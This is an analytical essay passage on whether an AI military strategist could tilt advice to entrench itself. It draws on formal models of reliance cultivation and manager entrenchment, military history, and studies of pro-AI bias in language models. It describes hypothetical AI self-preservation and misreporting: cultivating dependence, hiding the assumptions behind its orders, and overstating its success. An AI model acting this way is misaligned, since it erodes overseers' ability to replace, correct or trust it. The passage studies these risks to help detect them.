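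If each round is a daily briefing, the run lasts about three months of working days. An inspector who arrived in the fourth month would find nothing wrong with the advice, although officers would by then be following it in nearly half their decisions. A strategist that protected its post in order to win the war would show a different pattern, because its incentive to build dependence is strongest when somebody might replace it, however long it has served. The timing of advice that builds dependence is therefore some evidence of whether ambition or rewarded approval produced it.

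The adviser builds reliance and then stops only if reliance never fades. If reliance fades by 5% a round, the threshold for γ rises to about 0.952, so the adviser with γ = 0.95 no longer cultivates it. Cultivation can still be worthwhile if it builds reliance faster or sacrifices less reward, but the adviser then has to keep rebuilding the reliance that fades. In one case that Oberman computed, with η = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the adviser cultivates forever and reliance settles at two-thirds.

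The reward has no term for the adviser's survival, resources or role. Unlike the power-seeking theorems, Oberman's result needs only a single narrow reward. It does require the approval bonus, because if α is zero, no finite amount of reliance offsets the reward lost by not answering plainly, so the adviser always answers plainly.

Like those theorems, though, it describes the best possible policy, which training may not find. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They attributed this to unstable training. The closest they came to showing cultivation was a two-turn conversation in which the model learned to encourage a harmful choice because users who made it gave better ratings afterwards. That is still far from giving up approval for three months to gain it later.

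### What the user can still guarantee

Greater reliance can also leave users more exposed if the advice turns bad. Oberman measures this by the best result users can guarantee through the decisions they keep, assuming the adviser then sends the worst possible messages. Oberman proves that as ε rises, this guarantee can fall but never improve, whatever the user's goal.

The proof relies on a stronger adviser's ability to imitate a weaker one. An adviser that controls 50% of decisions can use 30 points of its influence exactly as an adviser that controls 30% would, and use the other 20 to tell users to do what they were about to do anyway. It can therefore cause every outcome that the weaker adviser could, so its worst case is at least as bad.

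This requires an assumption that Oberman calls Echo: for anything the user might do, some message (or random mixture of messages) recommends it and has the same effect. Without Echo, more compliance can weaken the adviser. For example, if its only message is "do B" but its objective favors A, obedience works against that objective. Oberman considers Echo realistic for a language model, which can write almost anything. The assumption is less secure for a narrow military tool, such as one that can only propose strikes and so can't recommend holding fire.

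In the paper's example, users acting alone always choose a hard task worth 1 over an easy one worth 0, and the adviser's answers and cultivating messages both point to the easy task. The user is then guaranteed 1 − ε per round, or about 0.53 when the adviser at γ = 0.95 stops cultivating. If a benevolent adviser at the same level of reliance always recommended the hard task, the user would get the full value of 1 every round, but the guarantee would still be 0.53. Good results would continue for as long as the adviser stayed benevolent, and the user could not tell from them how little would be guaranteed if the adviser changed.

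The replacement gap measures what a state would lose if the strategist left, whereas Oberman's guarantee covers a strategist that stays and gives bad advice. A state could have a small gap and a poor guarantee if its officers were fully able to plan but had stopped questioning the strategist's advice. Their high reliance would make the strategist harder to replace only if it had some further effect, such as letting their skills lapse or making them readier to accept plans that require the strategist.

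### Does approval rise with reliance?

The evidence on α comes from ordinary users, mostly asking about their personal lives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users of Anthropic's Claude. Conversations in which users handed over value judgments or personal decisions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. A positive α would produce roughly this pattern, although the study couldn't show how the same people would have rated a less directive answer. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted on such advice, often with regret. A preference model, which scores answers during training, did not strongly reward or discourage directive answers. So even if the bonus exists in raw ratings, it may be weak by the time it reaches training.

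Ratings may also miss what keeps people coming back. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports trials with 3,534 people. Over four weeks of using a relationship-seeking AI, how much people liked it diverged from how much they wanted to continue. If ratings mostly capture liking, α could stay small while reliance grew. A developer who rewarded return visits would be closer to rewarding reliance.

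Some developers do aim for return visits. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Slingshot AI, worked on the company's mental health chatbot in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*. In simulated conversations, choosing replies by predicted return visits alone gained less than half as much as using a balanced mix of 26 signals of user behaviour, because a single reply barely changes the chance that someone comes back days later. But rewarding only the user's agreement recovered over 90% of the mix's gain. Long-term rewards may therefore be too weak to train on directly, while a short-term substitute achieves most of the same gain. A military supplier that wanted its contract renewed could end up rewarding agreement for the same reason, without setting a high γ.

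Reliance can also grow without any cultivation. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Over that time they rated it as more competent and more useful, and reported being readier to act on its advice, whether or not it was personalised. The changes were small, but they suggest that plain answers build some reliance too. Oberman's model excludes this effect by setting η to zero for plain answers.

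If plain answers build reliance at half the rate of cultivating messages (0.005 against 0.01), then at γ = 0.95 the first cultivating message is worth only 0.087. That is less than what the adviser gives up by sending it, because much of the reliance would have come anyway. The adviser therefore gives its best answer every time, but reliance still climbs toward 100% if it doesn't fade. The state would become dependent without anyone seeking it and without the adviser ever giving self-entrenching advice.

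### From one user to a state

Oberman's model has one user, while a state has planners, commanders and ministers who rely on the strategist to different degrees. If the strategist can tell them apart, it can treat them differently. With the same numbers at γ = 0.95, cultivating an officer whose reliance grows at 0.01 yields a net gain in reward, but cultivating one whose reliance grows at 0.005 does not, because the first message gains only 0.095. Williams and colleagues found a similar split when only 2% of simulated users would reward harmful advice: the model learned to recognise those users and behaved well with almost everyone else. A state that surveyed its officers and looked at the average could miss this, especially if the few susceptible officers included the people who choose between plans.

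Staff rotation does little to discourage cultivation at realistic posting lengths. With daily briefings and two-year postings, about 0.2% of officers leave per round, which lowers the stopping level only from 47% to 45%. If each officer had a 5% chance of leaving after every round, and successors started with no reliance, the adviser's effective patience would fall from 0.95 to about 0.90 and cultivation would no longer be worthwhile. But successors probably don't start from zero, because they inherit procedures that their predecessors built around the strategist.

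Krueger and colleagues tried rotating the programs instead, so that one program's investment benefited the next program to arrive. This mostly removed the problem in their simple tests but did not work well in a simulated news recommender. A state could similarly rotate AI advisers between headquarters. But if the advisers were copies of one model and the developer pooled their ratings, that model would still benefit from each investment.

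Rival advisers could increase *c*, the approval an adviser loses by cultivating officers, because an officer who can see a better plan from another system will mark down the less useful one more heavily. At γ = 0.95, the adviser in the model stops cultivating if *c* rises above 0.19. But as Oberman notes, the model has only one adviser, and a rival might also give each system a reason to win officers over before the other does.

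A state might reward the strategist for results as well as approval. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built a robot that was rewarded only for how well it and a human partner cleared a table. The robot still managed its partner's trust. It moved plastic bottles first, and reached for the wine glass only once the person was unlikely to step in. When the robot was likely to drop the glass, it fumbled bottles on purpose so that an overtrusting partner would take over in time. Rewarding results still gave the robot an incentive to influence its partner's reliance, but tied that incentive to the robot's ability.

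The same thing happens in Oberman's formula if each unit of reliance also changes results by *g*, on the same scale as approval, so that the bonus α becomes α + *g*. If following the advice makes results worse by 0.5, the first cultivating message at γ = 0.95 is worth 0.095, and cultivation is no longer worthwhile. If following it improves results by 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.87, and even the adviser at γ = 0.90 starts to cultivate. So rewarding results discourages a poor strategist from building reliance but encourages a good one to build it. Some of that reliance would be worth having, but the part due to α would still exceed what the results justify. With so few real campaigns to learn from, training would probably rely on officers' ratings and simulations.

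### What the model leaves out

Nobody in Oberman's model can dismiss the strategist. If officials were slower to remove a strategist that their staff relied on, reliance would also protect its future approval, and cultivating reliance would be worthwhile at lower levels of patience. The model also lets reliance grow regardless of how good the advice is, whereas officers who watched several plans fail would presumably stop following it. And because the model measures reliance with a single number, it can't represent a staff that trusts the strategist on fuel but ignores it on diplomacy.

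The model also assumes that the user's own ability and goals stay fixed, but unused skills fade, and years of advice might change what a government wants. Both effects would make the state's position worse than the model implies. Oberman leaves them to future work.

The model assumes that officers either comply with advice or do what they would have done without it. It leaves out that people can use advice without following it, which favours the state. Oberman gives the example of a driver who is told to turn off, guesses that there is traffic ahead, and picks a different detour. A staff officer might likewise see a recommendation to move a brigade north, infer that the strategist expects an attack there, and prepare a different defence. Such an officer can guarantee at least as much as the model allows, and possibly a good deal more. Oberman shows that the two kinds of user have the same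 guarantee once they follow every recommendation, but it is still an open question whether the critical reader's guarantee falls steadily as they approach that point.

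## How have managers, officials and general staffs made themselves hard to replace?

Company managers can make themselves hard to replace through the investments they choose. Shleifer and Vishny (1989) argue in *Management Entrenchment* that managers spend too much of their firm's money on assets that are worth more under them than under anybody else. In one of their examples, a railroad has spare cash. Shareholders might do best if the firm paid the money out, but a chief executive who is the best available person to run a railroad will upgrade the railroad instead, because the firm needs him more as it invests more in the railroad.

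Shleifer and Vishny distinguish pet projects, which a manager likes for their own sake, from investments that make the manager valuable to the firm. The second kind raises the manager's pay later, when the board bases it on how much worse the firm would do under someone else. An executive can therefore gain from investing in railroads without enjoying running them.

### The manager's choice

In the model, a firm run by its present manager is worth the following, before it pays him:

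αB(*I*) − *pI*

Here α is the manager's ability in his line of business, not the approval bonus in Oberman's model. *I* is the amount he invests in that line, *p* is the price of each unit of investment, and B(*I*) is the profit per unit of ability, which rises with investment but by less with each added unit. The next best manager has a lower ability, α′.

The result also depends on the investment being irreversible, so that a successor inherits the assets and can't get the money back, and on the board negotiating pay only after the manager has invested. By then the board ignores what the assets cost and looks at the difference in profit between him and a successor, (α − α′)B(*I*).

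If the manager owns a fraction β of the firm, he does best for himself when:

β[αB′(*I*) − *p*] + (1 − β)*f*′B′(*I*)(α − α′) = 0

B′(*I*) is the profit that one more unit of investment adds per unit of ability, and *f*′ is the share of any increase in the gap that the manager receives as pay. The first term is the effect of further investment on the value of his shares, and the second is its effect on his pay. At the level of investment that is best for the firm, the first term is zero and the second is still positive, so he keeps investing until the loss on his shares cancels the gain in pay.

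As an invented example, let B(*I*) = 2√*I* and *p* = 1. The manager's ability is 1.2 and the successor's is 1.0. The manager owns 20% of the firm and receives half the gap as pay.

| | Best for the firm | Manager's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 1.44 | 2.56 |
| Value before pay | 1.44 | 1.28 |
| Profit gap over a successor who inherits the assets | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Manager's pay | 0.24 | 0.32 |
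| Value left after pay | 1.20 | 0.96 |

A successor who started afresh would invest 1.00 and produce a value of 1.00. If the board compares the manager with that successor, his 1.28 looks excellent, and he is the better manager. But the firm is worth 0.16 less than the 1.44 he could have produced, and it loses a third more profit if he goes. The board has no easy way to discover this shortfall, because it never sees the 1.44.

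After pay, the firm keeps 0.96. It would have done slightly better to hire the less able successor at the start, on the going wage, which is zero in the model. Once the manager has spent the money, though, the board is right to keep him, because the assets would earn 3.20 under the successor and 3.84 under him, or 3.52 after his pay. A board can therefore decide sensibly each time it considers replacing a manager and still leave the firm worse off than if it had never hired him.

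The manager gains very little. His pay and his share of the remaining value total 0.51, up from 0.48 at the best investment. Shleifer and Vishny point out that pursuing fairly small private gains can cause very large waste.

In the basic model, only the manager's own stake in the firm restrains him. If he owned half the firm, he would invest 1.69 and the firm would lose barely 0.01. If he owned a tenth, he would invest 4.41 and the firm's value would fall to 0.63, which is less than the successor could have produced from scratch. Shleifer and Vishny expect the board or a hostile bidder to step in if profits fall too low, but losses of around 0.16 could easily occur before then.

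### How much of the dependence is excessive?

Shleifer and Vishny concede that most investments that build on a manager's strengths are probably good for the firm, even though they also entrench the manager. In the example, 0.48 of the final gap of 0.64 would exist even under the best possible investment, so three-quarters of the firm's dependence on the manager is worthwhile. The other quarter comes from advice that favoured the manager more than the results justified. If the firm tried to eliminate the whole gap, it would make too little use of a good manager.

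The evidence for the excess is suggestive. Shleifer and Vishny cite research in which poorly performing firms lost market value when they announced takeover bids, which would be expected if threatened managers overpaid for businesses that gave them a new chance to keep their jobs. They also cite wasteful oil exploration, and acquisitions that reduced shareholders' wealth, especially where managers owned few shares. But they admit that it would be extremely hard to rule out the simpler explanation that managers just do what they like doing.

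A board may find it harder to judge whether an investment was worthwhile than to see that the firm has become more dependent on its manager. A state can likewise measure the replacement gap without first settling why the strategist recommended a plan. Rationing capital is one of the remedies that firms base on this insight.

### From the firm to the war plan

For a state, the investment is whatever it commits that will be worth more under its present strategist than under another planner. In the strait example, plan B commits the state to scattered units that only the strategist can coordinate hour by hour. How long this entrenches the strategist depends on how easily the state can reverse it. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, hiring workers is a poor way for a manager to entrench himself, since a successor can fire them, while building a specialised plant that the firm could sell only at a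 heavy loss works much better. Scattering units for a week is similarly easy to reverse, but disbanding the brigade headquarters that used to command them would be much harder to reverse.

The model applies to anyone who values a job. Shleifer and Vishny describe a secretary who keeps files in a system nobody else can follow, and a plant manager who always has a project under way that only he can finish. An AI strategist could make itself hard to replace in the same ways. It might issue good orders without recording the assumptions behind them, so a new planner would have to work out mid-campaign why a reserve division was sitting idle. It might also overlap each phase of a campaign with the next, which would be efficient but would leave no pause in which to change planners.

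Relationships can entrench a manager too. Some of a firm's most valuable agreements are unwritten and rest on the manager's personal reputation. Steven Spielberg, for example, threatened to stop making films with Warner if his friend Steve Ross, its chief executive, left. Shleifer and Vishny use such agreements to explain why a company's share price can jump when an executive dies suddenly, even though firing the same executive would have been a mistake. When he dies, the firm stops paying his wage and probably inherits many of the agreements, whereas if it fires him, he can take them elsewhere.

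Suppose an allied headquarters gets used to settling airspace disputes directly with the AI strategist. After a year, the two have hundreds of small understandings about who gives way to whom, and the allied officers trust them because the strategist has always kept to them. Unlike a written agreement, these understandings might not survive a change of planner, so the state would have to weigh the risk of losing the ally's cooperation whenever it considered replacing the system.

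A manager whose skills no longer suit the firm may change its business so that it needs them again. Shleifer and Vishny imagine a chief executive with a marketing background whose firm now needs a cost-cutter. He buys a company with well-known brands, which makes his marketing skills useful again. Similarly, an AI strategist that plans supply convoys worse than a rival model might recommend a campaign that depends on electronic warfare, which it still plans better than the rival. The advice would increase the state's dependence on the strategist just when a better convoy planner was available.

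Pay is the hardest part of Shleifer and Vishny's model to apply to an AI strategist, which receives none. But its training may reward it for something that grows with the replacement gap, such as high ratings from officers who can't manage without it. In that case, β represents the weight that training puts on the state's results after all costs, and *f*′ how strongly the reward rises with the state's dependence. A strategist that cared only about those results would choose the best investment, 1.44, as would a manager who owned the whole firm. It might still protect its post for fear of a worse successor, but the manager in the model doesn't have that motive.

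### Officials, secrecy and budgets

A company can compare its manager with others in the industry, but this is harder for a government, which has only one tax office and one foreign ministry. The German sociologist Max Weber thought that bureaucracy became almost impossible to remove because it was so good at its work. Beetham (1997), in *Bureaucracy*, quotes his remark that "the dictatorship of the official is on the advance", which Weber attributed to officials' unique capacity for the complex tasks of a mass industrial society.

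Officials' job security also has respectable origins. According to the passages published as *Max Weber on Bureaucracy* (Weber, 1922), bureaucracies try to give officials secure posts, orderly promotion and pensions, and democratic feeling supports these protections because they limit a superior's arbitrary power. The same protections also make it harder to remove an official who gives poor advice.

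The essay on bureaucracy in *From Max Weber* (1946) describes secrecy as a source of officials' power, alongside expertise. A politician facing trained officials is like an amateur facing a specialist, and officials can widen the gap by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret. Some secrecy is necessary, particularly in diplomacy and war, but Weber complained that officials keep much more secret than their work requires because it protects them from criticism.

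However, Weber made two points that limit these conclusions. The first is that a state depends on its bureaucracy as a whole, while any single official can be replaced. An invader can usually keep a country's officials and change only the people at the top, because the bureaucracy works for whoever controls it. An AI strategist could be both the adviser who proposes the plan and the system that carries it out. If so, a government couldn't dismiss the adviser and keep the system, as it can dismiss a senior civil servant and keep the bureaucracy.

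Weber also denied that being indispensable means having power. If it did, he observed, slaves would have ruled the societies that depended on their labour. A state that would do much worse without its strategist might still decide its own war aims, as long as its officials could refuse a plan and get another. Dependence becomes more dangerous when the strategist also controls what officials know about the alternatives, so Weber's argument about secrecy matters more here than his argument about permanence.

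The American economist William Niskanen formalized a similar suspicion in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). In his model, a bureau seeks the largest budget it can get. Its political sponsor knows what the bureau's services are worth but not what they cost, and the bureau makes the sponsor a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

Suppose a government values *Q* squadrons at 10*Q* − *Q*², and each squadron costs 6. The best number is two, which are worth 16 and cost 12, leaving a surplus of 4. But the air force can offer four squadrons for a budget of 24, which is exactly what they are worth. If the government thinks it must choose between four and none, it has no reason to refuse. It then gets twice the best number of squadrons and no surplus. Nobody has lied about what the squadrons can do, and they may all perform superbly, but the government has wrongly accepted that it couldn't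 buy fewer.

Niskanen's critics disputed both of his model's assumptions, that sponsors are passive and that officials want large budgets. A legislature can ask for the price of two squadrons or three, or it can hire auditors. The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued that senior officials gain little from a bigger payroll and would rather run small, prestigious units close to ministers and hand routine work to other agencies. An adviser with those preferences would entrench itself differently, by holding on to the few decisions that mattered most.

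A 1971 study cited in Van Evera's *Militarism* (2001) found that in every year since the Second World War, the US military had asked for 25 to 35% more than the President and Congress thought adequate. This fits a desire for larger budgets, but it also shows that the President and Congress repeatedly refused the full request. Services that expect a cut also have an obvious reason to ask for more than they want.

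### Military advice that suits the military

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera applies this reasoning to war. He argues that armed forces, like other organisations, seek size, wealth, autonomy and prestige, and protect their "essence", the established missions and methods on which their members' careers depend. To persuade civilians to pay for forces, they argue that foreign states are hostile, attack is easy and conquest is valuable. These arguments also make war look more reasonable, though armed forces do not generally want it.

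The clearest evidence comes from rivalry between armed services, because they face the same facts but have different interests. In the 1930s the US Navy favoured a forward strategy in East Asia, which would need a large fleet, while the Army favoured defending the continent with large ground forces. A Japanese admiral said in 1934 that his navy would accept even war with the United States "if it will get us a budget". In the late 1950s US Air Force intelligence believed in a wider "missile gap" with the Soviet Union than Army or Navy intelligence did, and the gap justified the Air Force's budget.

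Defence ministries find military advice hard to check. According to Van Evera, secrecy, technical complexity and unanimity within the organisation strengthen a military's monopoly of information. For a long time the Soviet armed forces told civilian analysts so little that the analysts had to work from Western figures. In the 1960s many US Air Force officers saw serious faults in a proposed aircraft, the RS-70, but speaking against their chief of staff would have ended their careers, and Congress almost forced the administration to build it.

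An organisation can also grade its own work. During the Battle of Britain, the British government claimed to have destroyed 2,432 German aircraft, but German records later showed that 1,408 were lost. Most of these had crashed on land, so the Royal Air Force could have counted wrecks, but it relied on its pilots' reports. In Vietnam, by one estimate, American bombing often did less than half the damage that the Air Force claimed. An AI strategist that both planned strikes and assessed the damage would be in the same position. If it overstated its success rate, every plan that relied on that rate would look better.

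Wartime advisers often reported past success while urgently asking for more resources. In 1967 General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, said that with his 470,000 troops the war might last five years or go on indefinitely, but that another 95,000 would let him win it in three years. His estimate may have been honest, but the government could test it only by sending the troops.

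People can do all of this without being cynical. Van Evera thinks officers may come to believe their own side's arguments after hearing them often enough, which he calls "blowback". An organisation also tends to know only what its own tasks require. If an air force has spent decades studying bombing, its officers will understand what bombers can do much better than what diplomacy can, and their advice will favour bombers even if they are all sincere.

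The political scientists Barry Posen and Jack Snyder both asked why armies have so often preferred to attack. Using organisation theory, Posen reasoned that an offensive reduces uncertainty by letting an army fight to its own plan, justifies larger forces, and gives civilians less opportunity to interfere. In *Ideology of the Offensive*, Snyder found organisational biases behind the offensive war plans of 1914, even where the motive was self-defence.

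His French case is the closest to self-entrenching advice. Republican politicians wanted the army to rely more on reservists, whom the generals thought fit mainly for defence. The army chose a doctrine of all-out attack, which needed long-serving regulars under professional officers, so only the existing army could carry it out. The generals may also have had other reasons for believing in attack, but the doctrine protected them just as upgrading the railroad protected its chief executive.

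### Germany before 1914

Van Evera's strongest cases are imperial Japan and Germany under Wilhelm II, who reigned from 1888 to 1918. German officers lived apart from civilians and often despised them. The country had no body of civilian experts who could challenge the military's view of security. The head of the Kaiser's military cabinet saw him privately three times a week, and the secretary of war saw him once. Between 1871 and 1914, military pressure forced out two chancellors and four other ministers.

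Under Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the navy also appealed directly to the public. It planted thousands of newspaper articles and sent well-known professors around the country to argue for a larger fleet. The Navy League, which it created in 1898, had more than a million members by 1906. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg complained in 1909 that the resulting public mood made a reasonable foreign policy impossible.

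The army's influence came mainly through its war plan. General Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the general staff, wanted to invade Belgium to defeat France quickly. When a senior diplomat, Friedrich von Holstein, heard of this in 1900, he replied that if the chief of staff thought it necessary, diplomacy had a duty to adjust. Bethmann Hollweg later wrote in similar terms. The plan thus set the limits of German foreign policy, over which the general staff had no formal authority.

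Barbara Tuchman recounts in *The Guns of August* that on 1 August 1914 the Kaiser briefly believed France might stay out of the war. He told Schlieffen's successor, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. The staff had stopped updating its separate plan for the east the year before. After the war, a German railway general published a book arguing that the trains could have moved most of the army east in two weeks. The Kaiser couldn't judge that evening whether Moltke was right, because the only people who understood the timetables were the ones telling him there was no alternative.

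This case clearly shows how a state can lose the ability to choose between plans. It is less clear that the general staff's advice was self-entrenching. The staff may have dropped the eastern plan simply because it expected to fight France in any war with Russia, and put its effort into the plan it thought likely. Germany also had strong enemies on two open frontiers, which justified much of the army's size and prestige.

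Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, shows that the German officers' faith in attack was shared across Europe, even though the machine gun, barbed wire and several recent wars had shown the strength of defence. The French general Ferdinand Foch even argued that faster-firing guns helped the attacker. He reasoned that if 2,000 men attack 1,000 and each fires once a minute, the attackers have an advantage of 1,000 bullets a minute, which rises to 10,000 if each fires ten times a minute. But the ratio is still two to one, and he left out the fact that the attackers are in the open. French politicians, including the president, believed in the offensive too. Military propaganda may partly explain why so many civilians shared the mistake, but a shared mistake is weaker evidence that the military's interests were behind it than a mistake only soldiers made.

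The case against Tirpitz's fleet is stronger. His supporters claimed that a strong German fleet could win by attacking and that a weaker one could win by defending. They also claimed that Britain was aggressive enough to strangle German trade but too timid to resist a German naval build-up. Van Evera concludes that these arguments were propaganda, since nobody who saw them together could believe them all. That goes a little too far, because the campaign's thousands of articles had many authors, and people do hold contradictory beliefs. Schlieffen's war plan is better evidence. The army had its own reasons to belittle a rival, but the state's main plan, for a war with France and Russia, made no use of a fleet that was costing huge sums.

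### How far does the theory hold?

Van Evera accepts that the theory explains few wars, although those few include both world wars. He counts only Germany before 1914 and imperial Japan as full cases of militarism. He also found no clear pattern of officers being more eager for war than civilians. Israeli commanders pressed for war in 1967, for example, while German generals tried to restrain Hitler before the Second World War.

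His finding that officers are not generally hawkish depends on a debatable decision to exclude countries such as pre-war Germany, Austria-Hungary and Japan, where he thinks the military had come to believe its own propaganda. With those countries included, officers do look somewhat more hawkish. His explanation may be right, but he presents it only as likely. He also says that nobody has made a complete survey.

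American evidence suggests that military officers are often cautious about using force. Richard Betts compared the advice of the Joint Chiefs of Staff with that of civilian leaders in Cold War crises. He found that the stereotype of belligerent generals intimidating peaceful civilians "is not supported by the evidence", as quoted in Zenko's *Op-Ed Militarism*. The former defence secretary Robert Gates recalled that the biggest doves in Washington wore uniforms. In surveys from 1998 and 1999, civilians without military experience were more willing than soldiers to favour the use of force, according to the Independent Institute's review of *Choosing Your Battles*.

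But that caution may come from supervision. *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?* (Sechser 2004) found that states under military government were significantly more likely to start armed conflicts than states under civilian control. Officers have reason to hesitate when civilians can punish them for a failed military action. Countries with military governments may differ in other ways, such as having more dangerous neighbours, so the comparison doesn't prove that oversight causes restraint. Still, the finding makes it risky to assume that American officers would stay cautious without oversight.

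An adviser can entrench itself without wanting war. An army that opposes an invasion can still insist on its preferred methods if the invasion goes ahead. *Military Influence And the Post-Vietnam Use of Force* (1989) examined the cases since 1973 in which the United States had considered using force. It found that the military was neither the most bellicose nor the most influential voice when presidents decided whether to act, but that senior officers had considerable influence over how to act. An AI strategist's role would also grow mostly through decisions about how to act, such as the choice between plans A and B. Even if the strategist always advised restraint, its advice about the remaining plans could still be self-entrenching.

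Evidence about doctrine therefore bears more directly on the question, and the critics' best results come from it. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, Posen tested organisation theory against balance-of-power theory in interwar France, Britain and Germany. He found balance-of-power theory, which explains doctrine by the threats a state faces, more useful. In Britain, for example, by Van Evera's account, the Royal Air Force resisted civilian demands to shift money from bombers to fighters, and even in May 1940 the Air Staff tried to shut down the Spitfire and Hurricane production lines. Organisation theory predicts this preference, but the civilians were frightened enough to overrule it, and the fighters won the Battle of Britain.

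Elizabeth Kier's *Imagining War* (1997) rejects the assumption that all armies seek size and autonomy through attack. Kier argues that culture explains the doctrines armies choose, and that military organisations' needs and the international system cannot. When politicians set the terms of conscription, for instance, a military's response depends on its own beliefs about what such soldiers can do. French officers between the wars believed that conscripts who served for only a year could manage nothing more ambitious than a careful defence, so they chose a defensive doctrine. If the assumption were right, they should have resisted that doctrine much harder.

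Kier's account suggests that self-entrenching advice would be hard to spot by its content. If armies with the same interests can reach opposite doctrines, a government can't predict which plan an adviser will recommend from its interests alone. The outcome of a war won't always show whether the plan was bad, either. In *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940*, Porch disputes Kier's claim that doctrine led to the French and British defeat and blames poor execution instead. Historians disagreed about this even with archives and more than half a century of hindsight, which a government reviewing last month's campaign would not have.

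The military evidence indicates that armed forces tend to favour missions, budgets and assessments that suit them, and the examples of rival services are hard to explain otherwise. But these preferences determine policy mainly where civilians lack the knowledge or the will to overrule them.

### Where an AI strategist differs

Van Evera's explanation is largely about officers' careers. Most officers can sell their specialised skills to only one employer, and most must retire in mid-life unless they win one of a few senior posts, so a growing organisation can save an officer's career. An AI strategist has no salary, pension or next promotion, so it lacks the most common reason people have for entrenching themselves. But its supplier has revenue to protect and may pass that interest on to it through training.

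A government that uses one AI system everywhere would also lose the benefit of rivalry. When the Air Force overestimated the missile gap, the Army and Navy had lower estimates, partly because they didn't want the Air Force to get the money. If all three services and the defence ministry had consulted copies of one model, they might have received the same inflated figure four times and mistaken the repetition for independent agreement. An AI system could criticise its own plan without the career risk faced by an Air Force officer who criticised the RS-70. But a second copy may share the first one's blind spots and raise only objections that the plan survives.

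Training makes the largest difference. It took two world wars to change the political habits of the German officer corps, whose training now covers the results of the military's past activism. A developer can change an AI system far more quickly. In Shleifer and Vishny's terms, the developer could set *f*′ to zero, so that the strategist gained nothing from being hard to replace. The manager in the example would then choose the best investment of 1.44 even with a very small stake in the firm. But the developer would first have to find out which parts of the training reward dependence, and officers' ratings may reward it without anyone noticing. A supplier whose income depended on renewing the contract would also have some reason not to search thoroughly.

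## Do today's AI models tilt their advice toward AI, and how could a state test its own?

Current AI models tilt some of their advice toward AI, and several also favour the company that made them. The evidence comes mostly from experiments that asked models about careers, salaries, investments and news stories. None of them tested whether a model favours military plans that would enlarge its own role over plans that would shrink it, which is what a state would want to know about its strategist. A state could run that test itself, using the published work to help design it.

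### Do models favour AI in general?

In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus tested eleven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. They first asked the models 100 open questions about what to invest in, what to study, which career to follow and what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the models' top-five lists, usually in first place. Nearly every list about study or start-ups included it, compared with 61% of career lists and 41% of investment lists.

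This isn't necessarily bias, since AI may have been among the best options and nobody knows how often a good adviser should name it. The questions also asked for the "top" or "most promising" options "right now", wording that makes models more likely to recommend AI.

The next experiment therefore used a question with a known answer. The models estimated the standard pay for 2,004 American jobs in government records. Half were AI jobs, each matched with a non-AI job from the same year, occupation, state, industry and wage level. The models overestimated pay by 11% for the AI jobs and by 3.5% for the others. Trabelsi and colleagues then took 495 pairs and swapped only the job titles. The AI jobs in these pairs actually paid 2.7% more, but an AI title raised the models' estimates by 10%.

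The models also overestimated the number of degrees and certificates that AI programmes awarded, by 28% more than for neighbouring computing programmes (95% interval 13% to 46%). This makes it less likely that they simply overrate anything high-tech. All eleven models leaned toward AI on both salaries and degrees.

A similar exaggeration could decide the choice between the two plans for the strait. Suppose plan B's true chance of success with the strategist were 77%, and the strategist overestimated it by 4%. It would report 80%, making B look better than plan A, at 78%. However, Trabelsi and colleagues gave the models no tools and switched off or minimised their reasoning. A strategist would probably reason at length and consult exercise records, so its errors might be smaller.

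Whether a model favours AI can also depend on how someone asks. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models how much they trusted human experts and algorithms, and the models rated the human experts higher. But when the researchers showed them how a human and an algorithm had performed and asked them to bet on one, they disproportionately chose the algorithm, even when it had clearly done worse. A strategist might likewise express great respect for human staff and still recommend plans that bypass them, so a state would learn more by examining the plans it recommends than by asking its opinion of the staff.

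The study closest to strategic advice is about business. *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return* (Romasanta, Thomas and Levina, *Harvard Business Review*, 2026) tested several models on seven common dilemmas. The models mostly gave the fashionable answer whatever the company's circumstances. For example, they tended to recommend long-term strategies over short-term ones, and augmentation (using technology to help workers) over automation.

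The preference for augmentation suggests that models do not always favor replacing people. But in a military setting it could still widen the AI strategist's role, because a plan that pairs every officer with an AI system puts AI into every part of the campaign. The strategist could recommend such a plan because augmentation is fashionable, without giving any weight to its own position.

Older research tested whether models prefer text written by AI. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked models to choose between products described by a person and the same products described by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed the later published data. All five models chose GPT-4's descriptions at least 77% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. No model showed a detectable extra preference for its own text, although the data would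 almost certainly have revealed one of 5 points. The reanalysis is by the head of a company that measures how AI models describe brands, but anyone can recompute the figures from public counts.

These models are far out of date, so the size of their preference is weak evidence about a strategist in 2026. The finding that the models shared it matters more, because if a state asked a rival company's model to check its strategist's plans, that model might have the same preference and approve them.

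### Do models favour their own maker?

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Other models scored how favourable each answer was. Finke and Casper adjusted for how bad each story was and how gentle each model was in general, then measured how much gentler each company's models were about their own maker, on a scale where 1 would be total favouritism.

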